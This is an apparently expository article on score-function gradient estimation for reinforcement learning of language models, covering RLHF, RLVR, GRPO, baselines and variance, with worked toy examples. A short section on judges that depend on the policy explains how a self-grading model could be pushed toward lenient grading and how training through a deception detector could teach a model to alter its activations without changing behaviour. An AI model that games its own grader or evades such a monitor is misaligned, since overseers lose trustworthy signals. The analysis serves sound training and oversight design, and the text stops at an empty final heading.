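# What kinds of oversight signals gradient estimation can optimize

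## How a judgment becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by letting it act, scoring what it did, and adjusting it to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Once a large language model has learned to predict text, developers use these methods to make it follow instructions, solve problems or turn down harmful requests. The judge that assigns the scores may be a program, another model or a person. An *oversight signal* is any such judgment of an AI system's behavior, turned into a number that training is meant to raise.

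Researchers call the model in training the *policy* and treat it as a probability distribution. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible output $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, often billions of them. An *episode*, or rollout, is one sampled run of the policy on a task, from prompt to final output. It can be a single paragraph or a long working session. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on computer-terminal tasks with up to 64 turns and about 65,000 tokens (word fragments) of context, and each session still ended in one reward.

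### Three judges, one number each

Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts dates. A unit test is a small program that runs the function on known inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. If every test passes, the episode gets a reward of 1, and otherwise 0. The value 1 is a convention. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models, gave a reward of 10 for a verifiably correct answer and 0 for anything else, with a penalty of 10 for a response that reached the length limit before it finished.

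When no test can check an output, a second language model, the judge, can score it against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. For a summary of a medicine leaflet, the rubric might award three points for the correct dose, two for the main warning and one for plain language, and the total divided by six becomes the reward. A summary that leaves out only the dose scores 0.5, as does one that gets the dose right but omits the warning and is unreadable. The policy's update depends only on that score, not on the rest of the judge's assessment.

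The third judge is a person who approves or rejects, which again gives 1 or 0. People are slow, and training can require many judgments. The second-largest *Tulu 3* model, with 70 billion parameters, went through 400,000 episodes in this stage. Developers therefore usually collect a limited number of human judgments and train a *reward model* to predict them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the standard version. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, though they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The team then trained a model to give each response a number, such that the gap between two numbers reflects the odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other. In each episode that followed, the policy received a prompt and wrote one response, and the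 reward model scored it. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

*Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* introduced, keeps the same training loop but replaces the reward model with a check such as the unit test. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models and that developers are extending it to medicine, science and open-ended writing using rubrics and judge models. The distinction between the two acronyms has therefore become less clear, but it hardly matters for the mathematics, because all three judges produce the same kind of object.

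### The score-function identity

Training aims to raise the expected reward. Fix one prompt, write $r(y)$ for the number that the judge gives output $y$, and let $F(\theta)$ be the average of $r$ over everything the policy might produce. The gradient of $F$ is the direction in which to move the parameters. It takes four lines to put it into a usable form:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta F(\theta) &= \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y) \\
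&= \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) \\
&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \,\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line moves the gradient inside the sum, which is valid under mild conditions. The third multiplies and divides by $\pi_\theta(y)$. This is the key step because it turns a sum over more outputs than anyone could list into an average weighted by the policy's probabilities, which we can estimate by sampling from the policy. The fourth line uses the fact that the derivative of a function's logarithm is the function's derivative divided by the function.

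The quantity $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ is called the *score*, a term from statistics that is unrelated to the judge's marks. It gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make output $y$ more likely. The *score-function estimator* is the average, over sampled episodes, of each episode's score multiplied by its reward. Each episode therefore moves the parameters toward making its output more likely, in proportion to its reward.

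The recipe never differentiates the judge. In the second line, the gradient is taken only of $\pi_\theta(y)$, not of $r(y)$, because changing the parameters changes how often the policy writes a given program but not the verdict that program would get. Training therefore needs only the judge's number for each sampled output. The judge can be a compiler, a person with two buttons or, as Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) put it more generally in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, any function whose outcome one can simulate. Training also doesn't require differentiating the environment in which the policy acts, such as a web server. In an episode with many steps, the log-probability of the whole run is a sum of terms for the policy's decisions and terms for the environment's responses. The environment's terms do not contain $\theta$, so they vanish from the gradient.

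The identity predates its use in machine learning. Mohamed and colleagues trace it to several groups in the 1960s, including Miller in 1967, who was working on stable nuclear reactors, and Rubinstein in 1969, in early work on optimization by simulation. The obvious alternative was to change each parameter slightly in turn and rerun the simulation after each change. In *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, Baxter and Bartlett (2001) call it surprising that one simulation is enough for the full gradient. Williams derived the method for reinforcement learning in 1992 and called the algorithm REINFORCE. Operations researchers call it the likelihood-ratio method.

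### Baselines, advantages and GRPO

A toy case shows the estimator's main weakness. The policy has one parameter and two possible outputs, a program that passes the test and one that fails. It writes the passing program a quarter of the time. With the usual logistic parameterization, the score is 0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a fail. If the judge gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the expected gradient is 0.25 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.1875.

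Suppose the judge instead scores a pass as 11 and a fail as 10. It still rates the two programs in the same order, and the expected gradient is still exactly 0.1875. But each passing episode now contributes 8.25 and each failing one −2.5, so the small true value appears only when these large positive and negative contributions cancel.

The remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, a number such as the average reward, before multiplying by the score. This leaves the expected gradient where it was, because the score averages to zero: probabilities always sum to one, and the gradient of one is zero. The reward minus the baseline is the *advantage*, which is positive for episodes that did better than expected and negative for the rest. (Some methods rescale it as well.)

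Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that InstructGPT and *Tulu 3* both used, gets its baseline from a *critic*, a second network that learns to predict the reward from a partly finished episode. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, and it has a hard job when the only reward arrives at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper scheme, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). For each prompt the policy produces a group of $G$ outputs, the judge scores them all, and each output's advantage is its standing within the group:

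$$
A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}
$$

If two of eight attempts at a problem pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each fail about −0.58. Every token in an output receives the same advantage, regardless of how much it mattered to the result. A variant named Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In both versions, if all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no training signal.

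GRPO computes an output's advantage only by comparing it with other outputs for the same question, so it works better with many outputs per question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes this point when comparing GRPO with PPO, and *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question. Wei and colleagues report that open-source developers have largely stopped using critics since DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, though some recent critic-based methods have performed well against GRPO.

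### Two ways for a signal to fail

An oversight signal can fail to teach because its expected gradient is close to zero or because the gradient is large but points the wrong way. The first happens when the judge gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to do, and the second when the judge rewards something other than what its designers wanted. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ties these faults to separate properties of a reward model. Too little separation between the scores of likely outputs makes the gradient small, and low accuracy can push the policy in a bad direction.

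Even when the expected gradient is sound, it can be hard to estimate. Training estimates it by averaging over a finite batch of episodes, and random variation in which episodes are sampled can obscure the useful direction.

Wei and colleagues give a compact formula that keeps the two apart. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the estimator's average gradient and the gradient one actually wants (1 means perfect alignment), let $\nu$ be the variance of a one-episode estimate divided by the squared length of its mean, and let $B$ be the number of episodes in a batch. The expected alignment of one update is then roughly

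$$
\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu / B}}
$$

With $c = 0.9$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$, a batch of 100 episodes gives an alignment of about 0.27, a batch of 1,000 gives 0.64, and a batch of 10,000 gives 0.86. No batch size can raise the alignment above 0.9, because adding episodes reduces noise but doesn't correct a tilt in the average gradient. Wei and colleagues were concerned with the tilt caused by an imperfect critic's errors, but the formula applies equally when the judge tilts the gradient.

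In experiments on mathematics problems, PPO with heavy reliance on its critic beat GRPO at small batch sizes, where PPO's lower noise mattered most. GRPO did better with batches of 1,024 episodes or more.

The *signal-to-noise ratio*, the inverse of $\nu$, is the squared length of the expected gradient divided by the variance of a one-episode estimate. In the toy case it is 1/3 for the judge that gives rewards of 1 and 0, and about 1/616 for the judge that gives 11 and 10. Since $\nu$ is roughly the number of episodes needed to distinguish the gradient's direction from noise, training with the second judge takes about 200 times as many episodes. Subtracting the average reward raises the ratio to 3/4 for both judges.

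McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, called this count of episodes the gradient noise scale. Doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per update when the batch is much smaller than the noise scale, but mostly wastes computation when it is much larger. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude across tasks from image recognition to the video game Dota 2. Roberts and Tedrake (2008), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithms*, had already found that the signal-to-noise ratio predicts long-term learning performance well.

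The noise-to-signal ratio also depends on the policy being trained. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, computed the ratio exactly for a class of simple control problems and found that it typically grows as the policy nears an optimum, in some cases without limit. The same judge can therefore be easy to learn from early in training and nearly useless near the end.

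*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) indirectly measures how noisy gradient estimates are in language model training. The length of an estimated gradient should shrink as one over the square root of the batch size if the estimate is mostly noise, and stay about the same if it is mostly signal. When Li, Wang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics, they saw almost exactly the square-root decline from 512 up to 8,192 responses per update. The decline flattened only beyond that, most clearly between about 16,000 and 33,000 responses. Conditions were favorable, because they had removed the problems that the model always or never solved and favored those it solved about half the time. An ordinary update in such a run is therefore mostly noise. Training still works because the errors of successive updates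 tend to cancel, while the small component they share adds up.

Two different quantities are called variance. *Gradient variance* is how much the gradient estimate differs from one sample of episodes to the next, and lower is better. *Reward variance* is how much the judge's score differs between outputs that the policy is likely to produce for one prompt, and a signal with none is useless. The two toy judges have the same reward variance, 0.1875, but their gradient variances are 0.11 and 21.7.

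Because the score averages to zero, the identity makes the expected gradient equal to the covariance between reward and score. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the expected gradient must be small if the reward barely varies, provided the score stays within ordinary bounds. High reward variance does not guarantee a large expected gradient, however, since a judge that tossed a fair coin would produce plenty of variance and an expected gradient of zero.

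Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, tested the relation between reward variance and gradient size on language-model agents. They sorted training prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and measured the gradient from each group. The task reward's contribution grew steadily from the lowest-variance group to the highest. The contribution from the usual regularizers, a penalty for drifting from the starting model and a bonus for varied output, was the same size in all six. When the judge gave every attempt at a prompt nearly the same reward, training still changed the parameters, and most of that change came from the regularizers.

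## Which judgments have a gradient that can be estimated

A typical problem in operations research is choosing how fast a single server should work through a queue when both speed and waiting cost money. Often no formula gives the average cost, and a simulation returns a different number on every run. Simulation optimization, the field that developed around such problems, relies mainly on three families of gradient estimators. Likelihood-ratio methods require the probabilities of the system's random choices, pathwise methods require the slope of the outcome, and perturbation methods require only more simulation runs.

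### Likelihood ratios, paths and perturbations

"Likelihood-ratio method" is another name for the score-function estimator. Glynn (1987) derived it in *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation* for Markov chains, systems that jump at random from one state to the next. The method simulates the chain at a setting $\theta_0$ and multiplies each run's cost by the probability of that run at $\theta$ divided by its probability at $\theta_0$. The average of these weighted costs equals the expected cost at $\theta$. Because the sampling doesn't depend on $\theta$, the weighted cost can be differentiated run by run. At $\theta = \theta_0$, the derivative of the ratio is the score. The error shrinks as one over the square root of the computing effort, which Glynn notes is the best rate a sampling method can normally reach.

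The pathwise method, which operations researchers call infinitesimal perturbation analysis, separates the randomness from the parameter. For example, a sample $x$ from a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and variance 1 can be written as $x = \theta + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. If $\varepsilon$ is held fixed, $x$ changes by the same amount as $\theta$, so the outcome $r(x)$ changes at the rate $r'(x)$. The average of $r'(x)$ over many draws estimates the gradient. In *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation for Stochastic Systems* (1990), Glynn describes this method as typically harder to apply than likelihood ratios but often more accurate.

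The pathwise method fails for text because a language model picks each word fragment from a finite list, and with the noise held fixed, a tiny change in $\theta$ almost always leaves the pick unchanged. L'Ecuyer (1989), in *A Unified View of Infinitesimal Perturbation Analysis and Likelihood Ratios*, describes the same problem in a queue where serving a customer takes a long time with probability $\theta$ and a short time otherwise. The pathwise method fails there because the service time jumps from one value to the other, while the likelihood-ratio method works because the probabilities change smoothly. A reward model is a neural network and has a gradient with respect to its inputs, but that gradient can't be backpropagated through a choice between fragments.

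Perturbation methods change the parameters and run the system again. The simplest version, finite differences, shifts one parameter at a time by a small amount $h$ and divides the change in outcome by $h$. For $d$ parameters this takes $d + 1$ runs, or $2d$ if each parameter moves both up and down. According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Sequential Decision Making via Simulation*, the one-sided version has a bias proportional to $h$ and, with independent runs, a variance proportional to $1/h^2$. Fu (2005) warns in the survey *Stochastic Gradient Estimation* that a very small $h$ can even give the estimate the wrong sign. Fu also reports that an optimizer's error typically falls as $n^{-1/2}$ over $n$ steps with an unbiased estimator, but as $n^{-1/3}$ with finite differences. Cutting the error tenfold with finite differences therefore takes 1,000 times as many steps,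 instead of 100 times as many.

Reusing the same random numbers in both runs cancels much of the noise. *On the Convergence Rates of IPA and FDC Derivative Estimators* shows that this restores the $n^{-1/2}$ rate under the usual conditions for the pathwise method, if $h$ shrinks fast enough. But giving both runs the same seed is typically not enough, because they must also use each random number for the same purpose, and in a language model one changed fragment alters the odds of every later one.

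Doing a separate run for each parameter is impractical when a model has a billion of them. Simultaneous perturbation shifts all the parameters at once, each up or down at random, and needs only two runs regardless of the number of parameters, $d$. The resulting estimate is noisier because each parameter's estimate includes the effects of all the others, which cancel only on average. Even with a perfectly consistent judge, the variance of the whole estimate is $d - 1$ times the squared length of the gradient. Progress can be much faster than this variance suggests if only a few directions in parameter space matter. Evolution strategies, which become attractive on long tasks, average similar estimates over many random perturbations.

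### A pass mark on a bell curve

A small example shows how the three families differ. Let $x$ come from a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and variance 1, and let the judge return 1 if $x$ exceeds a pass mark $c$ and 0 otherwise. The probability of a pass increases with $\theta$, and its exact gradient is $\varphi(c - \theta)$, the height of the standard bell curve at $c - \theta$.

The pathwise method differentiates the verdict with respect to $\theta$ while holding $\varepsilon$ fixed. The verdict is then a step function of $\theta$, flat everywhere except at the jump where $\theta + \varepsilon = c$, which has probability zero. Every sample therefore gives a slope of zero, and the average is zero however many samples are drawn. This estimate misses the whole effect of $\theta$, which comes from samples that cross the pass mark as $\theta$ changes.

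For the score-function estimator, the score of this distribution is $x - \theta$, so each sample contributes $x - \theta$ if it passes and nothing if it fails. Writing $z$ for $x - \theta$, the average is

$$
\int_{c-\theta}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,dz = \varphi(c-\theta),
$$

which is the exact gradient. At $c = \theta$ its value is 0.399. The mean square of one contribution is 0.5, so the variance is $0.5 - 0.399^2 = 0.341$, and the noise-to-signal ratio is about 2. The estimator stays correct when the pass mark is far away, but it gets noisier. With $c$ three standard deviations above $\theta$, the ratio is about 745.

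Finite differences also work here, at a price that depends on $h$:

| Estimator, at $c = \theta$ | Mean (exact: 0.399) | Variance | Verdicts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathwise | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score function | 0.399 | 0.341 | 1 |
| Two-sided difference, $h = 0.1$, fresh noise | 0.398 | 12.4 | 2 |
| Two-sided difference, $h = 0.1$, same noise | 0.398 | 1.83 | 2 |
| Two-sided difference, $h = 0.01$, fresh noise | 0.399 | 1,250 | 2 |
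| Two-sided difference, $h = 0.01$, same noise | 0.399 | 19.8 | 2 |

The pathwise row is a warning against choosing an estimator by its variance alone. It has no noise and it is completely wrong.

### When the estimate is right on average

An estimator is *unbiased* if its average over many repetitions equals the true gradient. The derivation of the score-function identity moved a gradient inside a sum. According to Mohamed and colleagues, this step is valid if the probabilities change smoothly with $\theta$ and reward times probability stays suitably bounded as $\theta$ varies. A language model's probabilities are smooth functions of its parameters, and a finite vocabulary with a length limit makes the sum finite. Any judge with finite scores therefore meets these conditions, even if its scores change abruptly between similar outputs.

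The score-function estimator also requires that the set of possible outputs not change with $\theta$. Mohamed and colleagues illustrate this with a number drawn uniformly between 0 and $\theta$, where the reward is the number itself. The average reward is $\theta/2$, so the true gradient is $+1/2$. The score is $-1/\theta$ at every possible value, because widening the interval lowers the density throughout it. The score-function estimate therefore averages $-1/2$, which has the right size but the wrong sign. The estimator accounts for the lower density but not for the new, larger values that become possible as $\theta$ increases.

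The standard output layer of a language model gives every fragment some probability, so the set of possible outputs is fixed. But developers often let a model sample only from its most probable fragments, for instance the smallest set whose probabilities add up to 95%. A small change in $\theta$ can then move a fragment into or out of this set, which makes the average reward jump, and the scores do not reflect the jump. Sampling from the full distribution during training avoids this problem.

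Gradients are even harder to estimate for rules with no randomness. L'Ecuyer describes a repair policy that replaces every machine part when it reaches a certain age, where $\theta$ is that age. Neither likelihood ratios nor the pathwise method applied, and in 1989 L'Ecuyer knew of no alternative to finite differences. The score-function estimator could handle the pass mark in the earlier example because that threshold was part of the judge, but here the threshold is part of the policy. A language model that always picks its most probable fragment has the same problem, because its output stays constant as $\theta$ moves and then switches abruptly. If the model samples at random instead, the average verdict has a usable slope.

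Glynn's derivation also assumes that no run has probability zero at the setting used for sampling, since the likelihood ratio would then divide by zero. A language model formally meets this condition, but an output with a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly never turn up in training. The estimate is still unbiased, because unbiasedness averages over all possible batches, including the rare ones that contain the output. In every other batch, the output contributes nothing to the estimate.

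The episodes should also come from the current policy. Training programs often reuse a batch for several updates and use likelihood ratios to correct for the change in policy. Glynn showed that the variance of such a ratio generally grows exponentially with the number of steps it covers. If the steps are independent and each step's ratio has an average of 1 and a mean square of 1.001, the mean square of the product after 10,000 steps is about 22,000, so a few episodes get almost all of the weight. PPO and GRPO clip their ratios, which reduces this noise but adds some bias.

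### Judges that change with the policy

The score-function identity treats the judge as fixed. If the reward is itself a function of the policy's parameters, written $r_\theta(y)$, the product rule gives two terms:

$$
\nabla_\theta F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \,\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\, \nabla_\theta r_\theta(y) \,\big]
$$

Both Glynn and L'Ecuyer include the second term because their costs often depend directly on the parameter. In Fu's queue, for example, the cost is the average time a customer spends in the system plus $k/\theta$, where $\theta$ is the mean service time and $k/\theta$ is the price of a fast server. The price depends directly on $\theta$ and not on anything random. An estimator without the second term would omit the price and include only the time in the system, so optimizing with it would always favor a faster server.

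The usual estimator for language models omits this term, which matters when a model grades its own work. Suppose one parameter affects both the writing and the grading. The model writes answer A or answer B with equal probability and grades them 0.8 and 0.6. Raising the parameter makes A more likely, and with the usual logistic parameterization the first term is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (0.8 - 0.6) = 0.05$. If raising it also makes the model a stricter grader, so that both grades fall by 0.1 per unit, the second term is $-0.1$ and the true gradient of the average grade is $-0.05$.

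The estimator has the wrong sign for the change in the average grade, but that is probably better for oversight. Following the full gradient would make the model write the worse answer more often, because the same change makes it a more lenient grader. Dropping the second term removes the direct incentive to relax the grading, but the grading can still shift because each update changes the shared parameters. Training on self-assigned grades can also collapse for other reasons. Using a frozen copy of the model as the judge makes the second term exactly zero.

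The same formula applies to a score read from the policy's internals, such as the output of a detector for signs of deception in its activations (the intermediate values it computes while writing). The second term then measures how a change in the policy's parameters would change the score if the text stayed the same. A developer who differentiates through the detector includes this term, which directly trains the model to change its activations, whether or not its behavior changes. Training with the score-function estimator alone favors outputs that get good scores, though the activations can still shift as a side effect.

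The usual estimator still works for some signals that depend on the policy. For example, developers often subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, proportional to the logarithm of the output's current probability divided by its original one. The second term of the gradient is then proportional to the average score, which is zero. If the reward is instead the output's probability, without the logarithm, the two terms are equal, so the usual estimator gives a gradient with the right direction but half the correct length.

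Perturbation methods measure the total change in reward, so they include both terms if the judge changes along with the policy. Training a self-grading model with evolution strategies would therefore push it toward lenient grading, an effect that the score-function estimator leaves out.

### Judgments about a set of outputs

Some judgments have no meaning for a single output. Diversity is a property of several answers together, and so is the quality of the best of $k$ attempts, which matters when a user can try repeatedly and keep one success. The identity still applies if one treats the whole set as a single output. Because the policy writes the $k$ answers independently, the log-probability of the set is the sum of the individual ones, and for a set-level reward $R$

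$$
\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(y_1,\dots,y_k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(y_1,\dots,y_k) \sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i) \Big].
$$

In this form every answer gets the same credit, including those that contributed nothing. One can subtract from each answer's credit the reward the set would have earned without it. This doesn't change the expected gradient, because the subtracted reward doesn't depend on that answer. If the judge counts distinct approaches to a problem, two answers that share an approach each get no credit, since removing either one leaves the count unchanged.

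For best-of-$k$, the credit that remains is the amount by which an answer beats the best of the others, or zero if it doesn't. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, point out that this number is never negative, which leaves avoidable noise in the estimate. Subtracting the average credit of the other answers in the batch reduces the noise but introduces a bias, because those credits came from comparisons that may have included the answer in question. They instead recompute the other credits with that answer left out of the comparisons, then subtract the average. In a test with known gradients, the error of this version kept falling as the number of batches grew, while the error of the version without recomputed credits leveled off.

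The corrected advantage has a simple meaning. It is the average best score among groups of $k$ that contain the answer, minus the average best score among groups of $k$ that don't. For four attempts and $k = 2$, it compares as follows with the ordinary advantage, an attempt's reward minus the average of the other three:

| Attempts that pass | Ordinary: pass | Ordinary: fail | Best of two: pass | Best of two: fail |
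|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | +1 | −1/3 | +1 | −1/3 |
| 2 of 4 | +2/3 | −2/3 | +1/3 | −1/3 |
| 3 of 4 | +1/3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

When three of four attempts pass, every pair contains a success, so the best-of-two signal is zero, while the ordinary signal still penalizes the failed attempt. The set-level objective therefore shifts the training signal toward problems the policy rarely solves.

Takashiro and colleagues trained two small models on mathematics with $k = 2$, a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen. They compared their method with PKPO, an earlier estimator that is also unbiased but lacks the correction. On the Llama model, the correction lowered a proxy for gradient variance by 77%. The average success rate within 256 attempts rose by 2.4% on Llama and 5.2% on Qwen. GRPO, which rewards each answer separately, remained competitive when the number of attempts was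 very small. Several other recent best-of-$k$ methods use the same advantage up to a fixed scale or a normalization.

### What generality costs

The score-function estimator has only one number per sample, so it must use the variation among those numbers to estimate what a slope would give directly.

L'Ecuyer measured the difference on a system of 20 components that works as long as at least five do. The task was to estimate how the system's expected lifetime changes with the average lifetime of a component, and the exact answer was 1.5145. From the same number of simulated runs, likelihood ratios gave 1.485 ± 0.048 and the pathwise method gave 1.513 ± 0.002. The likelihood-ratio method would need several hundred times as many runs to match the pathwise method's precision.

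Part of the gap comes from irrelevant detail in the record of each run. L'Ecuyer also computed the score from a coarser record that kept only which component's failure brought the system down, when it failed, and which components were still working. In one test with a different lifetime distribution, this reduced the margin of error from 0.030 to 0.007, compared with 0.001 for the pathwise method. The equivalent for a language model would be to use the probability of its final answer, not of the whole text that led to it. That would require adding up the probabilities of every text that ends in the same answer, which is infeasible.

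Slopes help less when the judge is abrupt. In the bell-curve example, the judge could instead return a graded score, $\Phi(k(x - c))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This score rises from 0 to 1 around the pass mark $c$, more steeply for larger $k$. At $c = \theta$, increasing $k$ from 1 to 10 raises the pathwise variance from 0.012 to 0.965, while the score-function variance barely changes, from 0.346 to 0.342. As the judge gets steeper, fewer samples land on the slope but each contributes more to the estimate, until at a true pass mark none land on it. Mohamed and colleagues found that which estimator has the lower variance also switches for other functions, and concluded that no estimator is best for every signal. The pathwise variance is bounded by the square of the judge's steepest slope, however many parameters there are, but the score-function variance has no such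 bound.

The score-function estimator's extra noise is easiest to see when a judge adds up many features. Suppose an output has $D$ independent features, each normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1, the policy has one parameter for the mean of each, and the judge returns their sum. The pathwise method, which uses the judge's slope, finds the exact gradient from one sample. The score-function estimator multiplies each parameter's score by the entire sum, including the $D - 1$ features that parameter doesn't affect, so its noise-to-signal ratio is $D + 1$. With 100 features, it needs about 100 episodes to detect a direction that the pathwise method finds in one. Subtracting a constant baseline would not help, because the average reward is already zero.

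Mohamed and colleagues compared the estimators by fitting a model to breast cancer data with 31 features. With five samples per update, training was stable at a learning rate ten times higher with the pathwise estimator than with the score-function estimator. They also tried measure-valued gradients, which estimate each parameter's effect as the difference between two sampled outcomes. This method matched the pathwise estimator's variance without using any slope, but it needed two evaluations for every parameter. When the score-function estimator was given the same number of evaluations and a running average of past rewards as its baseline, it did better than the measure-valued method.

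## What baselines remove and what they leave

How much noise a baseline removes depends mostly on how often the policy succeeds. The most common baseline, the average reward, can add noise.

### Which baselines are allowed and which is best

Let $s$ be the score of an output, $r$ its reward and $b$ the baseline, so that each episode contributes $(r-b)\,s$ to the gradient estimate. Subtracting $b$ removes $\mathbb{E}[b\,s]$ from the expected gradient. If $b$ is the same for every output, this term equals $b\,\mathbb{E}[s]$, which is zero because the score has mean zero. A baseline can therefore depend on the prompt, on other episodes and, in a long output, on the text before the token being chosen. It can't depend on that token or on anything that follows from it. Using each episode's own reward as its baseline, for example, would predict the reward perfectly, but every advantage $r-b$ would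 be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

Many baselines meet the condition, and Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which one leaves the least noise. Summed over all parameters, the variance of a one-episode estimate is

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\,\|s\|^2\big] - \|\nabla_\theta F\|^2 .
$$

Only the first term contains $b$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

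$$
b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\|s\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]},
$$

an average of the reward in which outputs with a longer score vector count more. Any other constant adds $\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2]\,(b-b^*)^2$ to the variance. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call the expected reward the variance-minimizing baseline, as many others do, but this holds only if the reward and the squared length of the score are uncorrelated.

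Statisticians call this technique a *control variate*. It reduces the noise in an estimate by subtracting another quantity that fluctuates with the noisy one and has a known average. Here the subtracted quantity is $b$ times the score, whose average is zero. For a single parameter, the best choice of $b$ removes a share $\rho^2$ of the variance, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two quantities. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81%, and a correlation of 0.3 removes 9%.

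### Two outcomes and one parameter

Take again the policy with one parameter that writes either a passing program, with probability $p$, or a failing one. The rewards are 1 and 0, the score is $1-p$ for a pass and $-p$ for a fail, and the exact gradient is $p(1-p)$. With a baseline $b$, a pass contributes $(1-b)(1-p)$ and a fail contributes $bp$. The two contributions differ by $1-p-b$, so the variance of a one-episode estimate is

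$$
p(1-p)(1-p-b)^2 .
$$

Without a baseline this is $p(1-p)^3$. With the mean reward, $b=p$, it is $p(1-p)(1-2p)^2$.

| Pass rate $p$ | Exact gradient | Variance, no baseline | Variance, mean as baseline | Optimal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.00970 | 0.00951 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.105 | 0.047 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.0009 | 0.0576 | 0.1 |

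At a pass rate of one half, subtracting the mean reward removes all the noise, because a pass and a fail both contribute exactly 0.25. At 1% it removes only 2% of the variance, and at 90% it multiplies the variance by 64. With no baseline at a 90% pass rate, a pass contributes 0.1 and a fail contributes nothing, so most episodes give nearly the correct value of 0.09. Subtracting the mean reduces the contribution of a pass to 0.01 and raises that of a rare fail to 0.81. In this example, the mean is worse than no baseline whenever $p$ exceeds two thirds.

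When there are only two outcomes, success and failure, the optimal baseline is $1-p$, which removes all the noise at every pass rate. Greensmith and colleagues work through the same case, where the best baseline weights each outcome's reward by the probability of the other outcome, a result Dayan found in 1990. Even with $p = 0.01$, a single failed episode would give the exact gradient. This works only because making failure less likely must make success more likely, whereas a language model that avoids one wrong answer can still give countless others. Using this baseline also requires already knowing $p$.

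When successes are rare, estimating the gradient's direction takes about as many episodes with the mean reward as the baseline as it does with no baseline. The noise-to-signal ratio is $(1-p)/p$ without a baseline and $(1-2p)^2/(p(1-p))$ with the mean. At a pass rate of $p=0.01$, these are 99 and 97, both close to $1/p$. Even with the mean subtracted, 99% of the expected gradient comes from the 1% of episodes that pass, so training still depends on sampling them.

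The strange behavior at high pass rates mostly disappears when there are many possible outputs. Suppose the policy chooses among 1,000 equally likely outputs and has a separate parameter for each one's unnormalized log-probability. The squared length of the score is then 0.999 for every output, whether it passes or fails, so the optimal baseline is exactly the mean. If 900 of the outputs pass, subtracting the mean reduces the variance from 0.899 to 0.090. If only 10 pass, the variance only falls from 0.00998 to 0.00988. The mean removes a share of the variance roughly equal to the pass rate, so it never increases the variance here, but it barely reduces it when successes are rare.

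Large models probably resemble this second policy more than the first. Greensmith and colleagues show that the mean reward is a good baseline when the reward and the squared score are nearly independent. In a large model, the score combines contributions from many tokens and parameters, and its length may have little to do with whether the answer passed. The two are unlikely to be fully independent, though. If a model is confident in its correct answers, its scores on them are shorter, so the mean is higher than the optimal baseline.

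### Estimating the average from a group

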